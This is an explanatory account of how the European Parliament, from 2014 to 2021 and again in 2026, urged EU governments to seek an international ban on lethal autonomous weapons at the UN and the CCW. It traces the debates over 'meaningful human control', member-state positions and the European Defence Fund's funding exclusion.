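# European Parliament recommendations to the Council on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

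## How Parliament advises the Council on UN weapons talks

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 the European Parliament, the EU's directly elected assembly, has asked the EU's governments to support an international ban on them. It sends these requests to the Council of the EU (the Council), where ministers from the 27 member states decide foreign policy. Governments discuss the weapons at the UN General Assembly in New York and at the Geneva meetings of the states that have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately.

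Parliament's recommendations are not binding. How much they can influence the UN talks depends on who makes foreign policy within the EU and on how the two UN forums reach decisions.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon. The working definition above is broad enough to include weapons that navies have used for decades, such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American and allied warships. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, the gun searches the sky, picks out objects flying fast towards the ship and fires at them. Nobody approves each burst, and there would be too little time to do so usefully, since a missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's effective range of about 1.5 kilometres in five seconds.

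So the Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon, although few supporters of a ban have guns like this in mind. Parliament's test for an acceptable weapon is "meaningful human control", meaning that a person keeps real control over selecting and attacking targets. The ship's gun can plausibly pass because its crew chooses when and where to switch it on, it fires only at a narrow class of objects, and a sailor watching the screen can stop it. The same gun would fail if an army mounted it on a vehicle, let it patrol a town for a week and added people to its list of targets, even though the mechanism would hardly have changed. The test therefore depends on how soldiers use a weapon as well as how engineers build it, which makes it harder to write into a treaty than a ban on a particular device.

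Having a person decide whether to fire may not be enough either. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the operators fired with little means of checking that classification.

Governments have not settled either term. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, by the researcher Laura Bruun, covers the Geneva talks through 2021. India, Israel and Russia insisted that the talks cover only "lethal" autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Most delegations wanted to include non-lethal systems too, partly because these can also break the laws of war. France and Germany inspired a proposal that states prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones, an early form of what diplomats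 call the two-tier approach. Several delegations doubted that weapons could be separated by their degree of autonomy.

Delegations argued over whether the law requires people to exercise "control", "judgement" or "involvement". Most favoured "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those who opposed it. Because the talks run on consensus, this opposition kept the phrase out of the agreed wording.

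### Who decides EU foreign policy

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) sets separate rules for foreign and security policy. Article 24 rules out legislative acts in this field, so Parliament cannot use its greatest power, making law jointly with the Council. The European Parliament (2024) said that it influences external action as lawmaker and budget authority, and that most international agreements need its consent. Its lawmaking and budget powers can affect what the EU itself pays for, including weapons research, but not the instructions that governments send to their diplomats in Geneva. Parliament's consent would also not be needed if the member states joined a weapons treaty in their own names.

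Parliament's remaining role rests on Article 36, which obliges the High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, to consult Parliament regularly on the main choices in foreign policy, keep it informed and ensure that its views are "duly taken into consideration". The High Representative chairs the foreign ministers' meetings but cannot outvote any of them. The article also allows Parliament to question or make recommendations to the Council or the High Representative, and provides for a debate on foreign policy twice a year.

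The ministers decide unanimously under Article 31. A government that abstains can make a formal declaration, which frees it from applying the decision but requires it to accept that the decision commits the EU. The decision is not adopted if the governments making such declarations represent at least a third of the member states (nine of 27) and at least a third of the EU's population. The article also permits majority votes in a few cases, such as decisions that carry out an earlier one, but not for decisions with "military or defence implications". A government that wanted to keep its veto over a position on weapons could easily argue that the position has such implications.

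Unanimity requires wording that both Austria and France can accept, and they disagree on substance. According to Bruun, Austria argued at the 2021 talks that complying with the laws of war takes value judgements that nobody can delegate to a machine. France maintained that those laws do not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might even improve compliance.

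Article 29 lets the Council adopt a decision defining the EU's approach to a subject, which this account calls a common position. Member states must then bring their national policies into line with it. Article 34 requires them to coordinate in international organisations and at conferences, with the High Representative organising the work, and to uphold the EU's positions there. Without a common position, governments must still consult each other, but each can then vote as it likes. Enforcement is weak because the EU's Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over foreign policy. A government that departed from a common position would have to answer to the other governments, but probably not to a judge.

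A common position was worth asking for because it was the only way to turn what Parliament wanted into an obligation on governments.

### The path of a recommendation

Parliament produces three kinds of text that are easy to confuse. A law, in the usual procedure, needs the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, and it binds once they have adopted it. A resolution is a statement of Parliament's view, which it can address to anyone and vote on quickly, for instance at the end of a debate. A recommendation under Article 36 is advice on foreign policy to named recipients. Neither a resolution nor a recommendation has legal force. (The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions too, and those are a different matter.)

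Parliament may choose between the non-binding forms for convenience. In January 2020, the members coordinating its work on security and defence changed a planned text on joint defence projects from an own-initiative report to a recommendation, according to committee minutes (European Parliament, 2020).

The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the 81st session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2026) followed the usual route. It began in the Committee on Foreign Affairs, where Andrey Kovatchev, a Bulgarian member, was the rapporteur, who drafts a text and steers it through. The European Parliament's rules of procedure (2023) require the committee to vote on a written text. The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure implementing the parliamentary reform “Parliament 2024”* (2024) added a requirement that the committee follow the rules for own-initiative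 reports when it starts a draft, and allowed other committees to send it their opinions.

The second change matters for weapons because responsibility for them has moved. For years a subcommittee on security and defence worked under the Foreign Affairs Committee. In December 2024 Parliament made it a full committee with 43 members, by 448 votes to 161 with 40 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendment of Annex VI* (2024). The European Parliament's *Amendment of Annex VI* (2024) gives the new committee arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation, among other subjects, while the Foreign Affairs Committee keeps general foreign policy. Recommendations on the General Assembly cover subjects as varied as Security Council reform and vaccination, so they still start in the Foreign Affairs Committee. The new committee can contribute an opinion if it chooses, but the 2026 text cites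 only the Foreign Affairs Committee's report.

The draft goes from the committee onto the agenda of the next plenary session. It counts as adopted unless a political group, or a minimum number of members, objects in writing before the session opens. An objection opens the draft to amendments, which the full Parliament votes on. Until the 2024 reform, an objection also forced a debate, which is now optional. Parliament adopted its text on the General Assembly's 81st session on 20 May 2026. The last paragraph instructs Parliament's President to forward the text to the Council, the Commission and the High Representative, and to send it for information to the General Assembly and the UN Secretary-General.

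Two days later, the recommendation reached the member states' governments in the Council of the European Union's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary part-session* (2026). The Council's secretariat addressed this five-page list to the governments' ambassadors in Brussels and to ministers. It invites the Council to "take note" of 28 acts from that week's session, 13 legislative and 15 non-legislative. The recommendation is seventh among the non-legislative acts, between a text on fisheries and one on artificial intelligence in trade policy, and the list labels it a "resolution". The heading marks the list as an "I/A" item, a category that ambassadors and ministers normally approve without discussion.

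The Council of the European Union routinely takes note of Parliament's texts, which means that it acknowledges receiving them without implying agreement or promising to act. Its *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary part-session* (2021) used the same wording for the 43 acts of a session in July 2021.

The Council also does not have to reply to Parliament's recommendations. Article 36 sets no such duty or deadline, and neither do Parliament's rules on recommendations, which are internal and could hardly bind the Council anyway. By contrast, an agreement between the institutions gives the Commission three months to state what it intends to do when Parliament asks it to propose a law. Members who want a response to a foreign policy recommendation have to press for one through questions and the twice-yearly debates, or look for one in what the Council does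 next. The most likely place to find one is the Council's conclusions on EU priorities at the General Assembly. Parliament cited the conclusions of 23 June 2025 in its recommendation. If one of Parliament's demands appears in later conclusions, the recommendation may have had some effect, though governments could have reached the same view on their own.

### New York and Geneva

The General Assembly has 193 member states with one vote each. Weapons questions go first to its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and meets every autumn. The committee can adopt a draft resolution by majority, and the full Assembly then votes on it. No single state can block the text, but the resolution does not oblige any state to give up weapons.

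An Assembly resolution can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the conference negotiating it, and within days the Assembly adopted the treaty by vote. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons can stay outside.

The CCW is a framework treaty, opened for signature in 1981, to which its parties can add protocols on particular weapons. Each protocol legally binds the states that accept it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before armies had brought them into general use, a precedent that appeals to people who want to act early on autonomous weapons. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a protocol or even a mandate to negotiate one.

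States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party to the convention, has led the work since 2017, as Bruun described. Its first task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", and in 2019 the parties also asked it to consider, clarify and possibly develop the rules and working practices that apply to these weapons. The underlying disagreement has hardly changed since the start. Some states think existing international law is clear enough, and others want new rules. In 2021 the group met for 20 days, more than in any earlier year, ahead of the CCW's five-yearly review conference. The next review conference was in November 2026. Because the GGE can only make recommendations, a proposal needs consensus first among the experts and then among the parties.

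The EU can speak at both the UN General Assembly and meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but it cannot vote at either. It has been a permanent observer at the UN since 1974, according to EU Monitor's *Background note*. In resolution 65/276, the UN General Assembly (2011) reaffirmed that only states can be members, but allowed the EU's representatives to speak among the representatives of major groups and join the general debate. The United Nations reported that the resolution passed by 180 votes to none, with Syria and Zimbabwe abstaining, and that the EU's representatives would still sit with the observers and could not vote, co-sponsor resolutions or put forward candidates. The diplomat Pedro Serrano de Haro (2012), in *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations*, nonetheless considered the resolution a major breakthrough for a forum so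 attached to national sovereignty.

The EU attends CCW meetings in Geneva as an observer, not a party, and delivers statements that its members have agreed beforehand. In 2026 its right to speak was disputed. The member states are parties to the convention in their own right, and each can withhold consensus in Geneva. Each can also vote for a ban at the General Assembly in New York, whatever the others do.

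## 2014 to 2018: Parliament calls for a ban and a common EU position

### A first call in a text about drones

Parliament first called for a ban on autonomous weapons in a resolution on armed drones. Drone strikes outside declared war zones had killed an unknown number of civilians, and seven EU governments, including those of France, Germany and Poland, had asked the European Defence Agency to study a large drone they could build together. *Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (Salafranca Sánchez-Neyra, Danjean and colleagues, 2014) called on the High Representative, the member states and the Council to oppose unlawful targeted killings and bring armed drones under arms control. It also called, in a single line, for a ban on "the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons".

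The European Parliament's *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014) passed on 27 February by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions. Five groups sponsored it: the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberals (ALDE), the Greens/EFA and the left-wing GUE/NGL. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, believes the resolution was Parliament's first call to ban them.

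Members were voting on drones, so the large majority is weak evidence of how they saw autonomous weapons. A remote pilot decides when a drone fires. Members left "fully autonomous" largely undefined, and they did not say whether each government should pass its own ban or all of them should negotiate a treaty. The common position they wanted covered only armed drones. The vote also came very early, since the parties to the CCW had decided only in November 2013 to hold a first informal meeting on autonomous weapons, according to *Crunch Time*, a survey for the Dutch peace organisation PAX (Kayser and Beck, 2018).

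Parliament could also raise the subject in its annual recommendations on the General Assembly. Eugen Freund, the Austrian Social Democrat who drafted the 2018 recommendation, told the plenary that the report came "every year", according to the European Parliament's *73rd Session of the UN General Assembly* (2018). It is less clear how often the earlier recommendations dealt with autonomous weapons. Freund wrote in his draft that Parliament had requested a ban "on various occasions", but he did not name them. In a September 2018 motion on autonomous weapons, the EPP listed the recommendation of 7 July 2016 on the 71st session among earlier texts, so that one probably touched on the subject.

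The EPP did not list the recommendation on the 72nd session, which Parliament adopted on 5 July 2017 by 457 votes to 124. Neither Freund nor the EPP cited a recommendation for the 69th or 70th session. These texts may still mention autonomous weapons, but members evidently did not consider them especially important.

### The recommendation of July 2018

Freund (2018), in *Report on a European Parliament recommendation to the Council*, dealt with autonomous weapons in one of more than seventy paragraphs, between those on the illicit arms trade and landmines. He asked the Council to promote negotiations on prohibiting drones and armed robots that can strike without human intervention, to work towards an international ban on weapons "that lack human control over the use of force", and to urgently adopt a common position before the relevant UN meetings.

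Freund's paragraph uses different tests for the proposed negotiations and the ban. The negotiations would seem to cover a ship's gun in automatic mode, because it strikes without human intervention, but the ban might not, since the crew arguably keeps control over the gun.

Parliament kept both requests in the text it adopted in plenary on 5 July. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* quotes the requests for a ban and a common position from that text, and the Nuhanovic Foundation's *European Parliament Resolution P8_TA-PROV(2018)0312, Recommendations to the European Council* confirms the prohibition on armed drones and robots acting alone.

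Sources differ on how many members abstained. Parliament's register entry, the European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council on the 73rd Session of the United Nations* (2018), gives 390 votes to 103 with 10 abstentions, while the campaign gives 110 abstentions. The campaign's figure is more likely because it brings the total to 603 members, which is closer than the register's 503 to the 627 who voted on copyright reform the same day. The register also has an error in its 2017 entry, the European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council on the 72nd session of the United Nations* (2017), which lists "66 amendments" that must be abstentions.

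The recommendation came too late to shape the EU's priorities for the General Assembly session, the document it was best placed to influence. Commissioner Miguel Arias Cañete told members in the debate on 2 July that the foreign ministers had already adopted those priorities on 25 June (European Parliament, 2018). He saw "the same narrative and key priorities" in Parliament's draft. A government that wanted to act on the paragraph about autonomous weapons would have had to reopen the subject.

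### The resolution of September 2018

According to the Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018), the group had pressed the other groups for months to agree to a separate debate and resolution, rather than just a paragraph. Members tabled seven motions, and then six groups, the five sponsors from 2014 and the Eurosceptic EFDD, agreed on a joint text. The conservative ECR group did not join. The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) passed on 12 September by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions.

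This time members defined what they wanted to ban. They used the term lethal autonomous weapon systems for weapons that choose and strike particular targets while no person has "meaningful human control" over those two steps. Under this definition, a ban would not cover weapons that people meaningfully control, however automated they are. Its scope would therefore depend largely on what counts as "meaningful" control.

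Members' examples were less helpful because they ranged from missiles capable of selective targeting, which armies already have, to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight. Kayser and Beck report that Sweden had warned the expert group that some proposed definitions grouped existing anti-ship and air-to-air missiles with "Terminators".

Members declared that no weapons then in use by EU forces were lethal autonomous weapon systems. The EPP had made the same declaration in its own motion, specifying that it meant to protect systems built to defend troops, vehicles or populations against fast threats such as missiles and aircraft, which would include the ship's gun. The EPP added that a human operator should decide whether to attack an aircraft with people in it, a safeguard that had failed with the Patriot battery in 2003.

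Members wanted governments to adopt a common position that ensured meaningful human control, including while a weapon is deployed. They wanted it before the CCW parties met in November and "as a matter of urgency", as quoted in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018). That gave 28 governments ten weeks to agree unanimously. Members also urged the governments to work towards negotiations on "a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapon systems". This was more specific than the 2014 call because it named both the kind of law and the way to achieve it.

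The remaining clauses mostly supported these two. Members stressed the importance of preventing production of weapons that lack human control, and warned that faulty code or an enemy cyberattack could make them malfunction. They cited an August 2017 open letter in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies asked governments to prevent an arms race. They also restated their wish to exclude such weapons from EU defence funding.

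### The case against a ban

The most developed objection came from the EPP, the largest group and part of the coalition that sponsored the resolution. In *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, B8-0309/2018, Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018) warned that with "too many self-imposed restrictions" the EU could lose its technological edge, and perhaps advantages on a future battlefield, if other major powers did not accept similar limits. The eleven signatories included David McAllister and Elmar Brok of Germany.

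The EPP asked for a common position but not for a ban, and its definition was much narrower than the joint text's. A weapon would count as autonomous only if its makers had specifically designed it to modify its own logic, disregard its original task and change its rules of engagement without human interaction. Armies seem to have little reason to order such a weapon. If an army sent a drone to search a town for a day and attack whatever matched its list of targets, the drone could well be an autonomous weapon under the joint text, because nobody would have meaningful control over each attack. It would not be one under the EPP's definition, as long as it kept to its list.

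In the plenary debate (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2018), Bogdan Zdrojewski, a Polish member of the EPP, accepted that people must control these weapons but argued that regulation should not end up blocking work on them, because this would harm Europe's security. Anna Fotyga, for the ECR, doubted that a ban would reach the right countries. Experts had told members that no Western democracy had a fully autonomous lethal weapon. She said the danger came mainly from authoritarian regimes, which seldom submit to international law, and that a ban could become a tool of manipulation.

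Psaledakis (2018) reported that some members also feared legislation would hold back research on AI for everyday use. Software that helps a car recognise pedestrians can also help a weapon recognise soldiers. Neena Gill, a British Socialist who welcomed the debate, asked how the EU could ban the weapons without hampering civilian research.

Supporters were asking for an international ban, which was a fair answer to the fear of disarming alone. Bodil Valero, the Greens' security spokesperson, used the word "internationally" in her statement. Arne Lietz, a German Socialist, pointed to the ban on chemical weapons and argued that states should act before anyone produced, exported or used autonomous weapons. Reinhard Bütikofer, for the Greens, made a security argument for the ban, saying that if such weapons existed, they would probably not remain in the hands of states. Fabio Massimo Castaldo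 of the EFDD wondered whether the supposed military advantages would outweigh the risks of hacking, uncontrolled spread and crimes for which nobody could be held responsible.

The supporters did not fully answer Fotyga, because they did not explain what Europe should do if Russia or China stayed out of the treaty. But her argument would also count against most arms control, and the EPP was not prepared to go that far. It signed the joint text, which included the ban. Its own motion was probably an opening position in the negotiations. The EPP gave way on the ban and the narrow definition, and the claim that EU forces had no such weapons went into the final text.

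### What the High Representative told Parliament

Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, opened and closed the debate. She told members that humans should always make the decisions on the use of lethal force and keep sufficient control over the weapons, and that this was already the EU's position at the UN. The experts in Geneva had just agreed on a first set of possible guiding principles. Mogherini called these a good starting point, but Lietz described the talks as a failure.

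Mogherini acknowledged that, despite that agreement, member states held different views on some issues and had not agreed on any regulatory measure, whether a treaty or a political declaration. She wanted to settle the content before the legal form. Otherwise, she said, the result might be "an empty instrument" without the support of the states that mattered most. She promised to take Parliament's views fully into consideration and to raise the subject with defence ministers, but she did not promise a common position by November. Gill had asked what kind and degree of human control the EU considered meaningful, and Mogherini replied that this still needed defining.

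*Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sums up Mogherini's position in four points: international law applies to all weapons, humans decide on lethal force, the CCW is the right forum, and policy should not hamper civilian research. It adds that the resolution reflected this position, which was true of human control, but the four points do not include a ban. The Council of the European Union's *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the European Parliament* (2018), the secretariat's usual list for ministers to "take note" of, places the resolution twelfth among the non-legislative acts.

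### How the governments divided

Mogherini's caution makes sense given what the member states were telling the expert group. The table groups the EU governments whose 2018 positions were reasonably clear. The source for all of them except the United Kingdom is Kayser and Beck.

| Position in 2018 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Negotiate a treaty that prohibits the weapons | Austria |
| Adopt international rules, perhaps a new CCW protocol, but no complete moratorium | Slovenia |
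| Support, or interest in, a political declaration | Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Spain |
| Rely on existing law, or doubt the need for a treaty | Estonia, Greece, United Kingdom |
| No statement of their own at the expert meetings | Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Lithuania, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia |

Austria's position was closest to Parliament's. In April it became the only EU member among the 26 states calling for a ban. It then proposed, with Brazil and Chile, that the November meeting set up a group to negotiate a legally binding instrument on meaningful human control. Austria argued that states should set the limits before the weapons reached the battlefield, because without a clear norm each state would interpret for itself what was acceptable.

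France and Germany had proposed a political declaration in 2017 that would create no new legal obligations. Governments would affirm that international law applies in full, that humans remain accountable and make the ultimate decision to use lethal force, and that humans keep sufficient control over the weapons. The proposal was attractive because governments could agree on it fairly soon, and Luxembourg called it a "reasonable and achievable middle ground".

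According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018), Germany saw its joint declaration with France as a step towards new law, while France saw it as the end goal. France told the experts that a treaty was neither realistic nor desirable. Both countries also defined autonomous weapons very narrowly. France's definition required a weapon to operate without any human supervision and be able to rewrite its own rules, and Germany's included the ability to develop self-awareness. By both countries' own account no such weapons existed, so rejecting them would have little effect on their armed forces.

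Their backers also disagreed among themselves. Ireland saw merit in binding rules but called negotiations "somewhat premature" while states could not agree on what the weapons were. Belgium's government supported the declaration although its parliament had asked it to support a ban. The Netherlands was open to discussing a declaration and relied heavily on good design, testing and training to keep weapons under human control.

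Estonia argued against a treaty. It denied that weapons with autonomous functions are inherently unlawful, and held that an operator can sometimes gain control over force by giving up some of the ability to adjust it. Its example was the precision-guided munition, which steers itself after launch but is more likely to hit the operator's intended target.

The United Kingdom, then still an EU member, opposed new law. Its definition of an autonomous system was far more demanding than most, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that the British defence ministry told a parliamentary committee in June 2018 that it had "no plans to change" the definition. In the September debate, Ana Gomes, a Portuguese Socialist, named Britain and France as the governments most reluctant to act together and pointed to their experimental combat drones, Taranis and nEUROn.

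### November in Geneva

The Council did not adopt the common position that Parliament wanted before the CCW parties met on 21 November. The EU did make a joint statement at the meeting. The EEAS's *EU Statement* (2018) said that humans must make the decisions on lethal force and that weapons need appropriate human control throughout their life cycle. It asked the experts to continue in 2019 "without closing off any particular future option". All 28 governments could accept this wording because it left open whether there would be a treaty, which Austria wanted and France hoped to avoid.

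The CCW parties as a whole were no closer to agreement. Kayser and Beck found that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States considered any concrete step premature. Liechtenstein, which is outside the EU, had told the General Assembly's First Committee that the resistance of a very few states should not prevent the large majority from setting new standards, but the CCW's consensus rule allowed any one state to block them. The parties extended the expert talks into 2019 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The EU had asked for at least as many meeting days as the ten held in 2018, but the experts got seven.

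## 2019 to 2021: Parliament repeats the demand and the EU agrees a narrower text

### A missing year

Parliament probably adopted no recommendation on the General Assembly's 74th session, which opened in September 2019. The next recommendation, in June 2021, covered the 75th and 76th sessions, and the only earlier one Parliament cited in it was the July 2018 text on the 73rd. The May 2019 elections are a likely reason for the gap. Parliament had voted on its recommendations in early July in each of the three previous years, but in 2019 the new members held their first sitting on 2 July, before their committees had started work.

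The Geneva talks also moved slowly. *Contested views?* (Badell and Schmitt, 2022) is a study of EU positions that draws on seven interviews with diplomats and officials. It reports that the CCW parties approved ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on how people and machines interact, in 2019. The pandemic then reduced the expert group's 2020 meetings from two to one.

### The resolution of January 2021

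On 20 January 2021 Parliament adopted a resolution on how international law applies to artificial intelligence, by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the summary in Parliament's register, members recalled their earlier demands for a common position and for negotiations to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. They also insisted on an EU-wide strategy against the weapons and a ban on "killer robots". In the same passage, however, they wrote that such weapons should be a last resort and lawful only under strict human control, which is hard to reconcile with a ban.

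The confusion probably comes from a change in what the term meant. In 2018 members had defined lethal autonomous weapons as weapons without meaningful human control, so such a weapon under strict human control would have been a contradiction. The 2021 passage makes sense only if the term now covered any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, and the ban applied only to those that people do not control. Badell and Schmitt think Parliament's position had softened, because members now accepted that armies might use the weapons if human control was assured. This seems overstated, since the 2018 ban would not have covered weapons under meaningful control either. Still, a government that opposed a ban could now quote Parliament in its favour.

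Members said more than before about what control means. They wanted a person to be able to correct, halt or disable a military AI system at all times. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, they also wanted a human to make every decision to select a target and take lethal action. A ship's gun in automatic mode meets the first standard, because a sailor can stop it, but on a literal reading it fails the second, because nobody chooses the individual targets.

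Opposition rose from 47 members on the September 2018 resolution to 274 on this one. Members voted on the whole text, so the increase does not show how many had changed their minds about autonomous weapons. The text also asked the Commission to assess a moratorium on facial recognition, called for a ban on mass social scoring by public authorities, and dealt with courts, hospitals, self-driving vehicles and deepfakes, any of which could have led a member to vote against it. The European Parliament's procedure file lists opinions from four committees besides the one in charge, Legal Affairs.

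The rapporteur may have been another reason. Gilles Lebreton belonged to France's National Rally (RN) and to the far-right Identity and Democracy group, whose initiatives the other groups often refused to support. *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a statement he published the day after the vote, in which he called the text "the RN report". Some members on the left wanted to go much further than he did. Mick Wallace, an Irish member, proposed in committee that the UN ban the use of AI in military affairs, according to Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2013(INI)*. Anyone who agreed with him would have disliked a resolution that described military AI as an opportunity for European security. It is not possible to tell from the vote totals which of these motives members had.

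### The recommendation of June 2021

María Soraya Rodríguez Ramos, a Spanish member of the liberal Renew group, drafted the recommendation on the 75th and 76th sessions. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe (2021) reported that Parliament adopted it on 9 June by 477 votes to 89, with 127 abstentions. By then the 75th session had been running for nearly nine months.

The request on autonomous weapons is one sentence in point 1(f), a long point about arms control. In the Official Journal's Polish version, the European Parliament's *75. i 76. sesja Zgromadzenia Ogólnego Narodów Zjednoczonych* (2021), members encourage the High Representative, the member states and the Council to work towards starting international negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The instrument would prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems "bez istotnej kontroli człowieka", roughly "without meaningful human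 control". The English summary, the European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council concerning the 75th and the 76th sessions* (2021), uses "strict" instead of "meaningful", which looks like a loose paraphrase.

Rodríguez Ramos's draft probably did not mention the subject. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's work, lists 268 committee amendments. One added a citation of the September 2018 resolution, and two others proposed new points that mentioned autonomous weapons:

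- Amendment 82 asked the Council to take the lead in building a global regulatory framework, and to adopt a common position that insisted on negotiations for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons "without meaningful human control".
- Amendment 87 asked it to promote "a legally binding framework for autonomous weapons systems", in a list that also covered nuclear and chemical weapons.

In point 1(f), members kept the treaty from the first amendment, but left out its request for a common position on the weapons and changed "insists" to "encourages". They kept most of the list from the second amendment, but replaced the binding framework with "a clear definition" of autonomous weapons. The result was weaker than the 2018 recommendation, which had asked for a common position, because encouraging governments to work towards negotiations left each one free to decide how much effort to make.

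The plenary held 35 recorded votes on separate passages, none on point 1(f). Members voted separately on parts of point 1(c), which asked the Council to take more foreign policy decisions by qualified majority. Decisions on autonomous weapons would probably still have needed unanimity, so this change would hardly have helped there. The 216 members who opposed the recommendation or abstained were probably thinking mostly of passages other than point 1(f).

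### The EU's letter to Geneva

A week later, on 16 June, Lotte Knudsen, who headed the EU's delegation in Geneva, replied to a request for ideas that might win consensus from Marc Pecsteen, the Belgian ambassador chairing the expert group. She wrote on behalf of the EU and its 27 member states, so her letter, published as European Union (2021), is a good guide to what their governments could accept.

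| Question | Parliament, 9 June | EU letter, 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Start negotiations on a legally binding instrument | A "normative and operational framework", with no legal form specified |
| Prohibition | Ban lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control | No new ban; deploy the weapons only when people can exert enough control |
| Standard of control | "Meaningful" | "Appropriate/sufficient" |
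| Forum | None named for the negotiations | The CCW, "the relevant international forum" |

The two texts are closest on prohibition. Under the governments' text, a state may deploy a weapon only when people can exert enough control over it. In a treaty, that rule would work much like a ban on using weapons without such control, though Parliament had also wanted to stop their development and production. But the governments did not ask for a treaty, and they did not say who would judge whether control was sufficient, so in practice each army would judge its own weapons.

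The slash between "appropriate" and "sufficient" looks like a drafting compromise. France and Germany had used "sufficient" in their proposed declaration of 2017, and the EU had used "appropriate" in its statement of November 2018. France had objected to "meaningful" since at least 2016, when, according to Badell and Schmitt, it told the CCW that the word lacked precision. "Meaningful" is imprecise, but "appropriate" is hardly more precise.

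A larger difference is what people must control. Parliament had consistently meant the selection and attack of targets. The governments said that humans must make the decision to deploy a weapon, and allowed human control to take various forms at various stages of the weapon's life. For example, a commander might send out a drone that searches a town for a day and attacks on its own. If she understands how it works, has considered who lives there, and takes responsibility for the mission, her government could argue that this satisfies the letter. It would not satisfy Parliament, because no human would control the individual attacks.

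The governments also agreed that the laws of war apply in full, that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and that operators should understand how a system works and what it may do to its surroundings. They supported legal reviews of new weapons, rigorous testing and the voluntary exchange of good practice, and wanted the experts to discuss the possible benefits of the technology. Most of this restated existing law or described what a careful army would already do. The letter does not define the weapons, list unacceptable ones or mention the political declaration that many member states had supported in 2018.

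Parliament's vote can have had little to do with any of this. Josep Borrell, who succeeded Mogherini as High Representative in 2019, had already described the EU's position to members in nearly the same words. In *Parliamentary question*, he called the CCW the relevant forum and wanted to avoid hampering research. The governments may also have needed weeks to agree on the four-page text. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, later published the contribution as *EU joint contribution on possible consensus recommendations* (2021), without Knudsen's covering letter, which contained the sentence on the forum.

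Writing jointly was a change for the governments. In 2020 the EU delegation had wanted to submit a joint commentary on the guiding principles, but Austria and others objected. According to Badell and Schmitt's interviewees, an EU label would have created mistrust among other regional groups. Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg preferred to work with Brazil, Chile, Mexico and New Zealand in a group of nine that favoured a ban. France declined to join them, and Poland and Hungary were moving closer to the United States, which opposed new law. So the EU's strongest supporters of a treaty had their own reason to avoid acting through the EU. Parliament's requests for a common position did not address that reason, and such a position would have been a gain only if it was as strong as what Austria could say alone.

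### The European Defence Fund

Parliament had far more influence over funding. The European Defence Fund pays for joint research and development of military technology and has a budget of about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Parliament and the Council had to agree on its rules as co-legislators. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024) traces how the fund's rule on autonomous weapons developed. Turek is a lawyer at the Parliament and wrote in a personal capacity for Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. The Commission's first proposal did not exclude autonomous weapons from funding. A recital stated only that funding for weapons designed to strike without any human control should depend on developments in international law.

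Parliament proposed to exclude from the European Defence Fund lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", the test from its 2018 resolution. A source quoted by Agence Europe said that much of the negotiation over ineligible projects concerned these weapons. The negotiators reached a deal in February 2019. The Greens claimed the exclusion as their success in Greens/EFA's *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry* (2019) but, as its title suggests, disliked the rest of the deal. Parliament approved the deal that April by 328 votes to 231, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament narrowly adopts Interinstitutional Agreement on European Defence Fund*. All 27 governments voted for the regulation, which became law in April 2021.

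Article 10(6) denies funding for developing lethal autonomous weapons that strike people "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack. It still allows funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

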